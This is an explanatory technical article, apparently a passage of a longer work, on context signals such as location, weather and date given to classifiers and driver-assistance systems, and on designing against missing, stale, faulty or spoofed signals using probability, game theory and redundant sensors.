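# Context signals for deployed AI systems, and what happens when they are false

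## What context signals are and how they reach an AI system

A context signal is information given to an AI system, in addition to its main input, about the conditions in which it is running, such as the place, the date, the weather, the state of a sensor or the identity of the person speaking. Engineers use context signals because the same input can call for different outputs in different conditions, and because a signal can improve a system's behaviour without changing the trained model. However, whoever or whatever supplies the signal gains some influence over the output, and a false signal can make the system perform worse than it would with no signal.

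Drenkow, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Adaptive Deep Neural Networks via Bridge-Mode Connectivity*, describe a street-sign classifier in a car as an illustration rather than an experiment. The classifier is a program that takes a camera picture of a sign as its main input and returns a label such as "Stop" or "50 mph". In this example, the car also passes it three context signals: speed, location and weather.

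A car's speed affects how harmful a mistake is. In fast traffic, a classifier that mistakes a 50 mph sign for a Stop sign may make the car brake hard, while mistaking it for a 40 mph sign does much less damage. The classifier should therefore require stronger evidence to report "Stop" when the car is moving fast. The car's location changes how likely each sign is. Stop and Yield signs are common in cities and rare on highways, where 70 mph signs are common, so location can resolve the ambiguity when mud or a branch hides half the sign.

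Rain degrades the image, and a classifier with settings for wet conditions may handle it better. Some speed limits also apply only in the rain, so a car can read a sign perfectly and still get the limit wrong. Under its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, awards points to cars that show the correct limit when it depends on rain, the time or the season.

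A classifier that relies only on a sign's shape is easy to fool. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a test in which researchers projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree in front of the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera. The camera accepted the projections as real signs. With a map that gave the speed limit for that stretch of road, the car could have checked the signs against it.

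### Signals, operating conditions and channels

Computer science usually defines context broadly. *Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) defines it as any information that helps to characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. This definition excludes information that is irrelevant to the interaction. In Dey's example of an indoor mobile tour guide, the weather is not context because it makes no difference to the tour, but the presence of companions is, because they may affect which sites the visitor wants to see.

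A context signal is narrower and concerns a system's operating conditions, meaning where, when, for whom and with what equipment the system is running. Car engineers already use "operating conditions" in this way. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, equates a driving system's "domain" with the operating conditions for which its engineers designed it, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. A signal can differ from the actual conditions, as when a rain sensor reads dry on a wet road.

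A signal's channel is the route by which it reaches the system, such as a sensor, a metadata field, a menu setting or a line of text. One fact can travel by several channels. For example, intelligent speed assistance, which the European Union has required on all new cars since July 2024, warns drivers who exceed the speed limit. These systems use a front camera and a digital map, which *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) describes as complementary. They may also need information about which country the car is in, since default limits differ between countries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) allows the car to detect the country automatically or the driver to pick it from a menu. Both designs supply the same signal, but it can be wrong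 because of a positioning error in the automatic design or because the driver forgot to change the setting in the manual one.

### Four ways of feeding a signal in

Context signals let a system adapt without retraining. In most designs, developers first train the model to use the signal. After that, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same and only the signal's value changes, such as from "dry" to "wet" or from "city" to "motorway". A language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply, may need no special training for a given signal, because it can already read a sentence about the weather.

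The simplest design gives the network the signal as an extra input feature. A car's speed, say 62 mph, becomes one more number alongside the image pixels. Training determines how strongly the output depends on that number, and nobody writes the dependence down. If the speedometer was right throughout the training data, the model had no examples from which to learn what a wrong reading looks like.

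A designer can instead leave the picture classifier alone and correct its output with a prior, for example a table of how common each sign is on each type of road. For each label, the system multiplies the probability from the picture by the probability from the table, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, with S for the type of sign:

P(S | picture, place) ∝ P(S | picture) × P(S | place) / P(S)

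Here P(S) is the share of training pictures that show that sign. The rule is exact if, for a given type of sign, the place doesn't affect how the picture looks.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the prior. Suppose the only candidates are "Stop" and "50 mph", with equal numbers of each in training, so that the division changes nothing. A muddy sign scores 0.55 for "Stop" and 0.45 for "50 mph". If 2 per cent of such signs on motorways are Stop signs, the products are 0.011 and 0.441, and after rescaling "Stop" has a probability of about 2 per cent. Here the location corrects a likely mistake. Now suppose the car is in a town but the location channel still reports a motorway. A clean Stop sign scores 0.90 for "Stop" from its picture, which would be enough to identify it without the location. With the false location, the products are 0.018 and 0.098, and the probability of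 "Stop" falls to about 16 per cent.

Another design stores several sets of weights and uses the signal to select one. For example, when the rain sensor reads "wet", the car loads the classifier trained on wet-weather pictures. *DeepCert* (2021) provides some evidence for keeping more than one model. It compared neural networks for German speed signs as image quality worsened, and concluded that a single model was unlikely to perform best in all environmental conditions. Drenkow and colleagues replace the short list of stored models with a continuous range. With a short list, a wrong signal loads a whole model built for other conditions.

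A language model can receive a context signal as text in its prompt, which is the text it receives before it answers. For example, the prompt might include the sentence "The car is on a motorway in heavy rain." This is the most flexible channel, since anything that fits in a sentence can be a signal. It is also the hardest to keep separate from other input, because the prompt can also contain instructions, questions and quoted documents.

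The system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before a conversation to instruct and inform the model, and it often includes facts such as the date. A role label is itself a context signal, which tells the model whether a piece of text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, such as a search engine whose results return to the model as text.

### Systems that infer their conditions

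Some systems receive no context signal and infer their conditions from their own data. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its weights or internal activity to suit incoming data. Drenkow and colleagues point out that the model learns about its context only through that data.

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) keeps the weights fixed but also relies on inference. In its driving example, a car in the next lane brakes. Near a pedestrian crossing, this is evidence of a pedestrian whom the system cannot see. Elsewhere, the other car may only be slowing to turn, and copying it risks a rear-end collision. The method first predicts from the input which features matter, then bases its decision on those features. It learns to make the first prediction from human annotations on a small part of the training data. The paper reports gains over other methods of around 15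 per cent in simulated control tasks, 6 per cent in image classification and 5 per cent on recorded traffic.

Inference of this kind gives an outsider no separate channel to write to, but anything that degrades the main input may also degrade the inference. A smeared camera lens makes it harder for the system both to read the signs and to tell whether it is raining, while a separate rain sensor still works.

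### Missing, stale, faulty and spoofed signals

A context signal can fail in several ways. For each, the most important questions for a designer are who can write to the channel and whether the error is accidental or intended to cause harm.

A missing signal is the easiest to handle because the system can usually detect the gap. The European Commission requires a constant warning light when, for instance, dirt covers a speed-assistance sensor. The gap is harder to detect if software fills it with a default value without flagging the substitution, because the rest of the system then receives a normal-looking signal that may be wrong. An attacker can also cause a gap by taping over a lens, but controls only when the signal disappears, not what the system does next.

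A stale signal was once correct but no longer is. It usually comes from an honest source, such as a map company or a driver who chose the country last week. The Commission's rules require the car to keep a manually chosen country after the driver switches it off and on again. This is convenient, but the setting can become wrong when the car crosses a border. Maps go stale as well, and Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010), in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, noted that they leave out temporary limits at roadworks altogether. The Commission requires carmakers to offer new map data at least once a year. Euro NCAP gives one point for over-the-air updates at least every quarter and two for speed limits that stream continuously. These errors are unintentional and are concentrated where conditions have just changed.

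A signal is faulty if it is wrong without anyone intending it. Causes include staleness, breakage and misconfiguration. For example, a sensor may crack, a person may choose the wrong menu option, or a satellite position may place the car on an adjacent road. Because these errors are unintentional, testers can measure how often they occur and expect roughly the same rate later on similar roads.

What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes a demonstration of this sort with five new cars. A Volvo EX90 identified 76 per cent of speed limit changes and showed the right limit for 80 per cent of the drive, while a Kia EV3 scored 92 per cent overall. These figures do not separate the camera's errors from the map's. The route was only 35 miles long, whereas Euro NCAP's official test covers at least 2,000 kilometres, and Euro NCAP warned that the data did not represent the cars' real performance.

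Such error rates are of little use against a spoofed signal, which somebody has made false on purpose. In the example above, a broken positioning unit might report "motorway" in a town now and then, mostly where no Stop sign is in view. An attacker would send the same false value at the junction, and the system may be unable to tell the attack from the fault by the value alone.

Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, base their design on this difference. They propose road signs with machine-readable codes, visible in infrared for example. The signs use error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols so that a reader can recover the message when some symbols are damaged. This protects against small disturbances, whether random or deliberate. For large deliberate disturbances, they use game theory to seek a guarantee against the worst attack an intelligent attacker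 could make, rather than good average performance.

So it helps to list everyone who can write to each channel. Only the driver and passengers can reach the country menu, though a driver tired of the beeping might deliberately choose the wrong country. Anyone can trigger a rain sensor by pouring water on it. Euro NCAP also gives points to cars that receive warnings about local hazards, including bad weather, from other vehicles through a shared cloud service or short-range radio. Strangers' cars can write to that channel. Euro NCAP gives no points for passing on hazards that drivers report by hand. With a language model, the possible writers include anyone whose words end up in the prompt.

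### Authentication, corroboration and fallback

Authentication means verifying who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, usually with a cryptographic signature. It limits who could have written the message, but it does not show that the content is true. For example, a car with a broken rain sensor can send a correctly signed weather report that is wrong.

Corroboration means checking a signal against evidence that the same fault or attacker does not control. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) does this within a single image. Stop signs tend to appear with certain other objects, such as zebra crossings, so if an attacker alters a Stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign, the label no longer fits its surroundings. The check works as long as the attacker has not altered the surroundings too.

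Two sources that agree may still share an error. Bargeton and colleagues found that, on a motorway exit, a car's map and camera could both report a limit of 80 when the true limit was 50. The map had placed the car on the main road, and the camera had read a sign meant for that road. Any scheme that weighs the two reports must output 80. They added a detector for lane changes and a rule that the limit can only decrease on an exit lane, and their prototype output the correct limit of 50 even though both original sources were wrong. Formal results on how much weight to give a fallible source need some account of whether its errors are correlated with those of the other sources.

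Fallback is what a system does instead of relying on a signal. Under guidance from the University of York, a self-driving vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for can either hand control back to a human driver or reach a minimum-risk condition. Speed assistance can use a simpler fallback. If the system has no speed limit to go on and displays an assumed one, the Commission requires a prominent question mark beside the number. If the limit depends on something the system cannot take into account, such as the weather or a trailer, the system must assume the most common condition. That assumption can also be wrong. If the maker treats dry weather as the most common condition, a car on a wet motorway with a lower limit for rain will display the higher limit.

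## How far to trust a signal that may be false

A designer who adds a context signal to a system must decide how much weight to give the signal when it conflicts with the main input. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the designer knows how often the signal is wrong. If someone may be falsifying the signal, the known error rate can be misleading, and the designer needs guarantees that hold at any error rate.

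### Weighing a signal with Bayes' rule

Suppose a program has to tell apart two similar animals, species A and species B, which are equally common overall. An animal of species A is three times as likely as one of species B to produce the picture the program receives. The photographer also reports a location where B is 20 times as common as A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, combines the two ratios to give odds of 20 to 3 in favour of B, or a probability of about 87 per cent. The species classifiers in the next section use location in much the same way.

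This calculation treats the reported place as certainly correct. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the report is meaningless, for instance because the camera attached the coordinates of the photographer's home. In that case, the two species are equally likely before anyone looks at the picture. The probability of B given the report alone is then a weighted average:

P(B | report) = 0.9 × 20/21 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 0.907

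The place now gives odds of about 9.8 to 1 for B, down from 20 to 1. After the program also takes the picture into account, the probability of B is about 76.5 per cent. The program chooses A instead if trust in the report is below about 55 per cent, because the odds from the place are then below 3 to 1.

The allowance for error matters most when a signal is extreme. If the program trusted the place completely and A never occurred there, it would never identify an animal there as an A, however clear the picture. If it allows a 10 per cent chance that the report is meaningless, the place can favour B by at most 19 to 1, which a clear picture can outweigh. For the car in the previous section, whose location channel reported a motorway when the car was in a town, the same allowance would raise the probability of "Stop" from 16 per cent to about 40, although the car would still misread the sign.

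Under Bayes' rule, a picture that favours A also reduces trust in the report. A sound report makes A rare, so such a picture is more likely if the report is meaningless than if it is sound. In the example, the conflict lowers the probability that the report is sound from 90 per cent to about 83 per cent. More independent evidence for A would lower it further.

### Errors that someone chooses

The 10 per cent in this example is an average over all reports. As with the spoofed location in the previous section, an average gives little protection against someone who lies only when lying benefits them.

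In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 photographs, 100 show species A, a protected animal that smugglers want to pass off as B, and 1 per cent of the photographs have a false reported place. If these errors occur at random, about one photograph of A has a false place. But a smuggler could have falsified the place for all 100 photographs of A, which would account for every error. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an inspector who checked 200 photographs at random would expect to find about two false places either way. In the smuggler's case, a program that trusted the place at 99 per cent would give B a probability of about 86 per cent for each photograph like the one above, and would miss every protected animal.

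A long record of accuracy doesn't solve this problem, since a liar can report honestly until a lie becomes valuable. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) reject two common engineering assumptions for similar reasons. They don't assume that errors follow a known probability distribution or stay below a known size, because an attacker has no reason to make them do so.

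### When free information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision maker never expects to do worse by collecting free information before acting. This result counts against responding to these problems by leaving the signal out. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in a 1931 paper.

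The proof compares two ways of choosing. Someone who acts immediately picks the single action that does best on average over everything the information might have shown. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each finding. If no finding makes a difference, they can still take the action they would have taken anyway. In symbols, where e is a possible finding, a is an action and U is expected utility:

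Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e)

The sums run over the findings, and each maximum is over the actions. The left side is strictly larger if the information has any chance of changing the choice for the better.

In the species example, suppose that each report names either a region where B is 20 times as common or one where A is 20 times as common. For pictures that favour A by 3 to 1, a program that isn't told the place should always answer A, and it will be right 75 per cent of the time. If the reports are fully reliable, a program that uses them can be right about 95 per cent of the time. If a tenth of them are meaningless, this falls to about 91 per cent. If half are meaningless, following the reports would give only about 73 per cent, so the program should ignore them and always answer A.

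The theorem assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, replacing each old probability with the probability given what they have learned. It also assumes that collecting the information takes no money, time or other resources, and does not change the facts that determine how well each action turns out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Wheeler responds to purported exceptions in general, arguing that they involve a hidden drawback of learning, which the decision maker should weigh against the benefit. For example, a car that queries an online weather service may get a correct answer too late to brake. Both views give a designer reason to check whether getting the signal has such a drawback.

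The possibility that a signal is false does not by itself make it an exception to Good's result. The only new fact the program can treat as certain is that the report names B's region, and it can still assign some probability to the animal having been elsewhere. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to cases where the evidence itself is uncertain, such as a glimpse through fog that makes rain more probable but not certain. It uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on such evidence.

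The more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns what the decision maker expects, based on their own probabilities. Suppose the program assumes that 90 per cent of reports are meaningful when the true share is 30 per cent. It will follow the place and be right only about 64 per cent of the time, worse than the 75 per cent it would achieve with no signal. Spoofing makes this mistake likely, because the attacker chooses when the signal is reliable.

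### Messages from an opponent

Game theory is one way to work out how much a message is worth when its sender wants something. In a "cheap talk" game, a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Messages affect the outcome only through the receiver's action, and nobody can verify them. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing its own strategy while the other side's stays the same. Every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them.

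*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course slides, states that in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. The receiver can always ignore the message, so they never do worse than they would without one. The sender can always send the same message whatever the truth is, so that the receiver's action can't depend on the truth. This keeps the receiver from doing better than they could have without a message. The receiver therefore loses nothing by giving the message no weight.

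A designer rarely knows that an opponent controls a channel but may suspect it, and a possible liar calls for more caution than an equally likely fault. In the earlier example, the picture favours A by 3 to 1. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the report comes from someone who wants the program to be wrong, that person's best plan is always to name the wrong region, as long as the program follows the report. The report then favours B by only 6 to 1, compared with 9.8 to 1 when the same 10 per cent of reports were meaningless. B's probability falls to about 67 per cent, and the verdict turns to A once trust in the report drops below about 79 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for meaningless reports.

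Most senders share some of the receiver's interests but not all. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. Wolitzky works through a standard version in which the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount.

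For example, suppose a resident reports how wet a street is on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants drivers to act as if it were 0.1 wetter than it is. Drivers can't trust an exact report, because the resident would add 0.1. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, meaning "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Drivers respond as if the wetness were 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A resident who sees a wetness of exactly 0.3 wants drivers to assume 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the resident has no reason to exaggerate. If the resident's bias is 0.05 instead of 0.1, three messages are possible. If it is 0.25 or more, the resident can't credibly convey anything.

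A sender who always wants the same thing can still be informative. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants the buyer to purchase either one. The seller can credibly say which is better because it gains equally from either sale. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer. A designer should therefore ask whether the sender would benefit from lying about the particular fact, not only whether the sender is friendly.

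Cheap talk is also an extreme case, because the sender loses nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie, and describes a continuum between the two. Many physical channels fall on that continuum. It takes little effort to type a false location into a menu, but more to wet the rain sensors of a thousand cars.

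These results all assume a receiver who reasons correctly about the sender's motives. A trained neural network may respond to a message it should ignore, as in the *Adversarial Cheap Talk* experiment described below under robot controllers.

### Limiting the damage of false advice

If designers can't estimate how often a signal is false or tell who controls it, they can instead limit the harm it can do. Computer scientists have studied this approach under the name "algorithms with predictions". Their standard example is ski rental, in which a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100 but doesn't know how long the season will last. The problem represents any choice between a small repeated cost and a large one-off cost, such as whether to rent or buy servers.

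Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This never costs more than about twice what the skier would have paid with perfect foresight. The worst-case ratio between these two costs is called the competitive ratio.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) adds a forecast of the season's length and assumes nothing about its accuracy. It defines an algorithm's consistency as its competitive ratio when the forecast is perfect, and its robustness as its competitive ratio when the forecast can be arbitrarily wrong. A skier who always believes the forecast has a consistency of 1, the best possible, but the ratio has no upper limit when the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is for a short season, this skier never buys, and pays 1,000 instead of 100 if the season lasts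 1,000 days.

Their solution lets the forecast move the day of purchase, but only within limits set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If skis have a price of b, the skier buys at the start of day λb when the forecast is for at least b days, and at the start of day b/λ when it is for fewer. This rule provably has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ.

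With a price of 100 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is long and on day 200 if it is short. The two guarantees are 1.5 and 3. The table compares the costs with those of always buying on day 100.

| Forecast | Actual season | Lowest possible cost | Cost using the forecast | Cost buying on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (true) | 150 days | 100 | 149 | 199 |
| Long (false) | 50 days | 50 | 149 | 50 |
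| Short (true) | 50 days | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short (false) | 150 days | 100 | 150 | 199 |
| Short (false) | 200 days or more | 100 | 299 | 199 |

A true forecast of a long season saves the skier 50 compared with buying on day 100, while the worst false forecasts cost about 100 more than that rule. Some false forecasts do no harm. If a season forecast to be short lasts 150 days, the skier pays 150, less than the 199 that buying on day 100 would cost. In the worst case for forecasts of a long season, every false one precedes a season of exactly 50 days. The skier then gains on average only if such forecasts are right more than about two thirds of the time.

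The choice of λ still reflects a judgement about the source. With λ = 0.1, a skier with a correct forecast pays at most 1.1 times the lowest possible cost, but one with a false forecast may pay up to 11 times as much. With λ = 1, the skier ignores the forecast and buys on day 100. Kumar and colleagues also prove a second limit on the ratio of the skier's cost to the lowest possible cost. This limit grows with the size of the error, so small errors do less damage than large ones. For λ = 0.5 and a lowest possible cost of 100, a forecast that is wrong by 10 days raises the ratio to at most 1.7.

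Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that no rule with a fixed purchase day can do better, and credit two earlier papers with the same proof. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season. To pay no more than 150 when the forecast is true, the skier must buy by day 51. If the season then ends on the day of purchase, the skier pays 150 for a season that would have cost 51 in rent, a ratio of about 2.94. This ratio approaches 3 as the price of skis rises relative to the rent. A rule that does well when the advice is true must therefore risk some extra cost when it is false.

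The skier can improve both guarantees by choosing the day at random from a suitable distribution. For a price of 100 and λ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give an average ratio of at most about 1.27 with a perfect forecast and 2.61 with any forecast. Wei and Zhang prove that this trade-off is also essentially the best possible when the price is high. The guarantees assume that the adversary can't see which day the skier has drawn.

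Later work looks for better choices within the same limits. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms (2025)* starts from the robustness the user requires. For a robustness of 3 and a price of 100, buying on any day from 50 to 200 is acceptable, and the method uses the forecast to choose one. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover (2026)* extends the trade-off to a network problem in which an algorithm must select points so that every link has at least one selected end. The advice is a recommended selection instead of a number, but the same limits of 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ apply to algorithms that make no random choices.

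*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) applies the idea to machines that must act continuously and whose predictions of future conditions may be false. At each step, the controller blends the prediction with a safe default value, adjusting the weight on the prediction as the accuracy of earlier ones becomes clear. If the predictions are perfect, its performance approaches the best possible over a long run, and if they are bad, it stays within a bounded factor of the best. Part of the shortfall depends on PQ/(P + Q), where P measures the errors of the predictions and Q the errors of the default. This quantity never exceeds either P or Q. Li tested the method in simulations, including some with adversarial errors.

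The method can adjust the weight only if it receives the true conditions soon afterwards. A car usually gets this information about a wet road, but a species classifier may never get the correct label for a picture. Li also assumes that conditions stay within a known range. Guarantees of this kind limit total loss relative to the best possible, so they are less reassuring when a single mistake is intolerable, such as driving through a Stop sign.

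### Outvoting false signals

A designer can also add more sensors. If two thermometers should show the same temperature but one reads 10 degrees and the other 20, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. With three thermometers, the system can reject one false reading when the two correct ones agree. Aircraft compare duplicated sensors in this way, as a later section describes.

The same pattern holds for larger numbers of false sensors. A system can detect that up to s sensors are false only if it could still work out the true state after losing any s of them, and it can identify the true state only if it could do so after losing any 2s. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks (2025)* uses both conditions for a broad class of machines. If the sensors are identical, detection requires at least s + 1 sensors and identification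 at least 2s + 1, or two and three when s is 1.

Fawzi and colleagues extend voting to sensors that measure different things. A car's position and speed readings can't be compared directly, but a false speed will eventually conflict with the change in position. They study linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current one, and ask when a receiver that knows this function can recover the exact state from a series of readings. They assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls, but nothing about the size or pattern of the false readings.

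Their central result is that the receiver can correct for q attacked sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point in the series. Suppose two states differ on only four sensors, and the attacker controls two of them. The attacker can make those two show what they would show in the other state. Two sensors then support each state, and the receiver can't tell which pair is false.

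Secure estimation always fails once the attacker controls half the sensors. The receiver can tolerate at most one false sensor out of three or four, and at most four out of ten. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this maximum. However, it's hard to calculate how many false sensors a particular system can tolerate, and the most reliable method of recovering the state can take impractically long when there are many sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

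*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) disputes the limit and claims that the receiver can sometimes recover the state when the attacker controls half the sensors or more. This seems impossible without a further restriction on the attacker, because if either of the two thermometers could be the false one, readings of 10 and 20 fit both temperatures equally well. The paper compares only explanations that together involve at most s false sensors, whereas Fawzi and colleagues allow each explanation to have a different set of s false sensors. Unless the receiver has some other reason to exclude such explanations, the older limit is safer to design for. *Sparsity in control problems*, a 2026 survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, still gives half the sensors as the limit.

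A system needs a fallback when its readings have too little redundancy to identify the true state. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks (2025)* calls an attack severe in this case, and methods based on majority votes no longer apply. The readings may still narrow the possibilities to a short list, and a controller can then look for an action that is safe in every case on the list. For example, a car whose two thermometers read 1 degree and minus 4 can drive as if there were ice.

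Most of these results also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. They count an attack on the link between a sensor and the receiver as an attack on the sensor, so an attacker who takes over a radio link shared by three sensors may control all three.

Accidental faults can also affect several sensors together. Suppose three sensors each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, and their vote is wrong whenever two or more fail. The vote is then wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose half of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as ice that covers all three. Each sensor still fails 1 per cent of the time, but the vote is wrong about 5 times in 1,000, about 17 times as often. Extra sensors of the same type barely reduce this error rate,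 because the ice covers them too. The car on the motorway exit in the previous section had the same problem, since its map and camera both gave the limit for the wrong road.

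## Image classifiers told the place, date and noise level

Many species look alike but live in different places or appear at different times of year. For example, the European toad and the spiny toad are hard to tell apart in a photograph, but people tend to find them in very different parts of Europe. Phones and cameras usually store the place and time of a photograph in the image file's metadata, so a species classifier can often get this information without extra work.

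Researchers have repeatedly found that correct place and date metadata make species classifiers more accurate. There is much less evidence about wrong metadata, but in one test described below, a slightly wrong location gave worse results than no location.

### A separate prior for place and date

Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019) use two models in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*. One estimates the species from the picture. The other uses only the longitude, latitude and date to estimate how likely each species is to occur there at that time. The system multiplies the two results for each species and chooses the species with the highest product.

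This is the earlier rule for correcting a classifier with a prior, without the division by how common each species is in the training pictures. Omitting this step is correct if all species are equally common. If both models have learned that one species is ten times as common as another, the product includes that factor twice and favours the more common species by a factor of 100.

The model for place and date is a neural network that turns each place and date into a list of numbers. Each species also has its own list, and it scores high where the two lists match well. The network is trained on sightings, such as a spiny toad at a certain spot in May. For each sighting, training raises the score of the observed species and lowers the scores of the others, both there and at a randomly chosen place and time.

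Sightings show where a species is present but not where it is absent. If nobody has reported a certain beetle in a valley, it may not live there, or nobody may have looked. Mac Aodha and colleagues therefore use the photographer's identity during training, though the finished system doesn't need it. If someone who often photographs beetles visits the valley and doesn't report this one, that is weak evidence that it is absent. A visit from someone who photographs only birds is hardly evidence.

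The model still treats a species as absent where nobody has reported it, which Mac Aodha and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". This assumption helps the prior rule out wrong answers, but it also lowers the probability given to a species that has recently spread to a new region, even if the reported place is correct.

With separate models for pictures and locations, the system can still classify a photograph that has no location by using the picture alone. A single network trained on pictures and locations together may need a location every time.

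The rule also assumes that the place doesn't affect how pictures of a given species look, which is often false. Sand behind a lizard and coordinates in a desert are partly the same evidence, but the product counts both in full. For two collections of bird photographs, Mac Aodha and colleagues gave each picture the place and date of a separate sighting of the same species, taken from a database of birdwatchers' records. This made the place unrelated to the picture within each species, so tests on these collections could not have exposed the problem. They also tested the prior on photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife, and report a large improvement in accuracy overall.

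### Recent uses of place

Researchers still use this method. *RANGE* (2025) started with a classifier that correctly identified 66.1 per cent of the photographs in iNaturalist's 2018 collection, which covers 8,142 categories. Every location model it tested raised accuracy. *Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding* (October 2026) applies the same multiplication to the same collection. It improves how coordinates are turned into numbers, and the new versions generally did better than the originals.

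Some recent systems use location to rule out species entirely. *Tile-Based ViT Inference with Visual-Cluster Priors for Zero-Shot Multi-Species Plant Identification* (2025) describes a plant classifier for pictures from south-western Europe. Its developers kept only species with a suitable known sighting in France, Spain, Italy or Switzerland, which cut the list from 7,806 to 4,981. This is equivalent to giving the other species a prior of zero, which no picture can outweigh. The filter was safe here because the developers knew which region all the test pictures came from.

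*ChiroEcho* (2026), a classifier for bat calls, uses location to identify species it was not trained on. Its developers removed two species of the genus *Pipistrellus* from the training data. The classifier first identified the genus from the sound, then used the location to choose the species. It was right for 69.5 per cent of recordings of one species and 95.4 per cent of the other. Without the location it could not have named either species, because neither was among its possible answers. It never learned how the calls of these two species differ from those of their relatives, so the sound gives it little evidence to correct a false location.

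### Place and date as inputs to the network

Designers can also feed the metadata into the network that processes the picture. *BirdSAT* (Sastry, Khanal and colleagues, 2023) did this for 1,486 bird species from iNaturalist. The system converts the latitude, longitude and month into a list of numbers and adds it to the network's numerical summary of the picture. A final layer then predicts the species.

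They compared networks with and without metadata in two ways. In linear probing, they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only the final layer. In fine-tuning, they adjusted the other weights as well. The table shows the percentage of test photographs that each network identified correctly.

| Images used | Method | Without metadata | With metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photograph | Linear probing | 38.86 | 59.26 |
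| Bird photograph | Fine-tuning | 83.78 | 86.23 |
| Bird photograph and satellite image | Linear probing | 44.25 | 63.33 |
| Bird photograph and satellite image | Fine-tuning | 85.89 | 87.46 |

Metadata added about 20 percentage points with linear probing but only about 2 with fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuned networks had become much better at telling birds apart by sight, which left fewer cases for the location to resolve. The fine-tuning gain, from 83.78 to 86.23 per cent, still meant about 360 more correct answers among 14,831 test photographs, or 15 per cent fewer errors. Some of this gain may come from pretraining, because the networks with metadata had also received it then.

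The lower half of the table understates the value of location. The researchers used each photograph's coordinates to fetch the satellite image, so even the version "without metadata" received information about the place. A false coordinate would corrupt both the metadata and the satellite image, which would show the wrong place.

A correct date can also mislead a network if the designer encodes it badly. Sastry and colleagues use sines and cosines, which place values on a circle so that, for example, longitudes just east and just west of the 180th meridian are close together. But their printed formula for the month covers only half a circle, so if the code matches it, December and January are almost as far apart as two months can be. The network may learn to compensate, but it would need enough winter photographs.

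During early training runs, Sastry and colleagues noticed that their networks relied heavily on the metadata and, for several photographs, "seemed to ignore visual information completely". They then replaced the metadata with zeros 25 per cent of the time during training, so that the network also had to learn from the picture. This prepares a network for missing metadata, but not for false metadata, because the training still includes none.

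### Weights that depend on the signal

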